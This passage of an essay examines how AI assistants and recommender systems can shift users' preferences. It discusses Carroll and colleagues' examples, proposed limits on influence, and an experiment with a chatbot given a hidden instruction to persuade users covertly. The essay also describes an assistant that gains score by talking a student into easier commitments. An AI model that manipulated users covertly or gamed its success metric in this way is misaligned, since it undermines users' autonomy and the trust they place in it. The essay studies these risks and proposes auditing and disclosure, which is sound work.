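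In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores doing nothing at −100 and being shown more theories at 100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original state. The total scores over three steps depend on which version of Bob does the scoring.

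| Who scores each step | Do nothing three times | Show theories three times | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is at that step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show theories |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Show theories |

Scoring each step by Bob's state at the time is a simple way of aggregating his selves' judgments, since it adds up how each self rates the moment it lives through. Over two steps it favors leaving him alone, by 20 to 0, but from three steps on it favors turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time do something similar. They compare the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them, to scoring by the final state.

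Using Bob's original preferences is less safe than it looks, because it protects whatever state the system finds him in. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, this rule tells it to keep him one, and to pull him back if he recovers. The rule can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would keep urging him on.

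We can't identify the right scorer from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Diana is tired, scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she approves of the nudges once she is energized. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would be less sure about Diana.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either favor undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Their most cautious proposal allows a course of action only if every version of the person the system could bring about would score it at least as high as doing nothing. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, doing nothing is the only option this rule allows.

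An assistant that follows a person's commitments can still have an incentive to influence them. Suppose a company scores the student's assistant by how often she keeps her evening policy. If she studies on one evening in five and watches television on the rest, the assistant scores 20 percent under her September policy. If it talked her into a policy of resting, it could score 80 percent even though she spent her evenings exactly as before. A designer could remove this incentive by not rewarding the assistant for kept commitments, but the assistant would still need some standard of success, and most standards are easier to meet when the person asks for less.

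### Limits on influence, and who applies them

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want. It would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints.

| Constraint | Requirement | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among her wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a limit | How to measure conflict, and how much to allow |
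| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she is not too dissatisfied with how things went | When to ask her, and how |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far from where they would otherwise have gone | What "otherwise" means, and how far is too far |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences are not expected to grow | What counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it protects her options | How to measure confidence and options |

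Reflective endorsement uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so the covert adoption campaign could satisfy it. Epistemic integrity would rule out the streaming company's false claim about dropouts. Bounded influence comes closest to catching the praise and the omissions. It compares the person's expected preferences at each time *t* under the assistant, θₜ, with her expected preferences under some baseline, θₜ′, and sets two limits:

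d(θₜ, θₜ′) ≤ δ at every *t*, and Σ d(θₜ, θₜ′) ≤ B

Here d is a measure of distance, δ limits the gap at any one time, and B limits the sum of the gaps. Suppose that over three months the student's ratings of study would have been 8, 7.5 and 7 without the assistant, but are 7, 5.5 and 4 with it. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If B is 5, the assistant has exceeded the limit. But *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. If a tutor's advice would have taken her ratings to 7, 6 and 4, the gaps add up to only 0.5, well within the limit.

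The measure also treats good and bad influence alike. An honest assistant that changed her mind just as much by showing her earnings figures would have used the same share of its allowance. *Constructive Alignment* recognizes the related problem that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction.

It presents the constraints as a starting point and leaves the measures, limits and baseline for further work, but someone has to choose them and check the result. The assistant can observe the student's preferences only through her words and behavior, so it would have to estimate its own influence from conversations it helped steer. Its maker may profit from a generous limit. Although the student has the best claim to say what she endorses, her endorsement is what we are trying to check.

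It therefore makes sense to divide the job. She can set limits on the assistant's methods before it begins to influence her. People independent of the company can check the facts the assistant gives her and estimate how much it influences its users. That estimate needs a comparison group, since nobody can observe the winter she would have had without the assistant. The comparison would show the average effect on many users, not the effect on her.

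### How far assistants change minds

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment of this kind. They built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features, and had registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

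| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The change of 1 percentage point is too small to distinguish from no effect. This is partly because the hidden persuasion had few openings. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in that group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more chances. When it came up, the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But more openings didn't obviously help. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations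 as those whose chats had offered the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

Sustained conversation appears to matter more. During the first four weeks, the researchers had also paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented it favorably or gave a balanced account. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior as well as attitudes.

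Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't make people discuss politics. That reasoning doesn't apply to the student, whose assistant runs her calendar, so her plans come up daily. She also starts the long conversation herself when she asks whether she should leave her degree. The experiment also tested arguments that opposed people's existing views. An assistant that steered her toward rest would be encouraging a desire she already has at eight o'clock, and it could do so without arguing, by starting the next episode.

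Other differences suggest that an assistant would probably influence the student less. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. The student knows far more about her own life than most voters know about basic income, and she has to live with the result if she gets it wrong. The experiment also lasted only eight weeks, and it didn't measure what people planned to do or whether they gave anything up. So it doesn't give a good estimate of how far an assistant could shift someone's plans over a year.

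### Warnings, silence and other people

A company could tell the student that it earns more when she watches television. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports this general kind of preparation. But recognizing persuasion doesn't fully protect people from it. Velez and colleagues found that people rated the open conversation as much more likely to be an attempt to persuade them than a chat about autumn, by 1.55 standard deviations. The open conversation still moved them about ten times as far as the hidden version.

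Disclosure is more useful for deciding afterward whether to keep a commitment. Brown recommends systems that users can control and that explain their recommendations. For the resting policy, the student's record should include the conversations that led to it and the company's interest in the result. She would then have some of what she needs to apply Christman's test.

Limits on unprompted advice work differently, because they give the assistant fewer chances to influence her. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses a proposal that an assistant should ask permission before acting for someone in a new way. That would stop it from filling her free evenings with films unasked, but not from gradually making an old habit easier.

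A stricter rule would let the assistant speak unprompted only to help with a commitment she has already made, or to report a fact that bears on her reasons for it. It couldn't volunteer that she has earned a night off. But it might also have to stay silent if she were exhausting herself, when a friend would say so without being asked. Rules like this also don't affect the advice she requests, where the experiments suggest influence is strongest.

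For a large decision, such as leaving the degree, she would do better to talk to someone the assistant hasn't influenced. Brown notes that friends and relatives who know us well are a crucial source of self-knowledge. They have their own interests, as her father does in wanting her to be an accountant, but they are unlikely to all share the streaming company's. She could also spend two weeks without the assistant and see whether the resting policy still appeals to her. Asking a second company's assistant is quicker, but it may have picked up similar habits in training. Outside reflection takes too long to do every Tuesday, so it is best kept for decisions that are hard to reverse.

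She can't easily detect a bias that affects every user slightly. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could send it the same prompts over time and look for changes. A personal assistant is harder to audit because its answers depend on each user's private history. Auditors could create test users with invented histories, some of whom have resolved to study, and check whether the assistant steers them all towards television.

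Suppose the student learns in April how the company's assistant led her to the resting policy. This doesn't automatically restore her September policy. The adoptive father shouldn't give up his child just because the government's campaign was wrong, and she may by now have good reasons of her own to rest. But the assistant should stop treating the new policy as settled. For example, it shouldn't cancel her exam registration based on that policy until she has thought it over with someone else.
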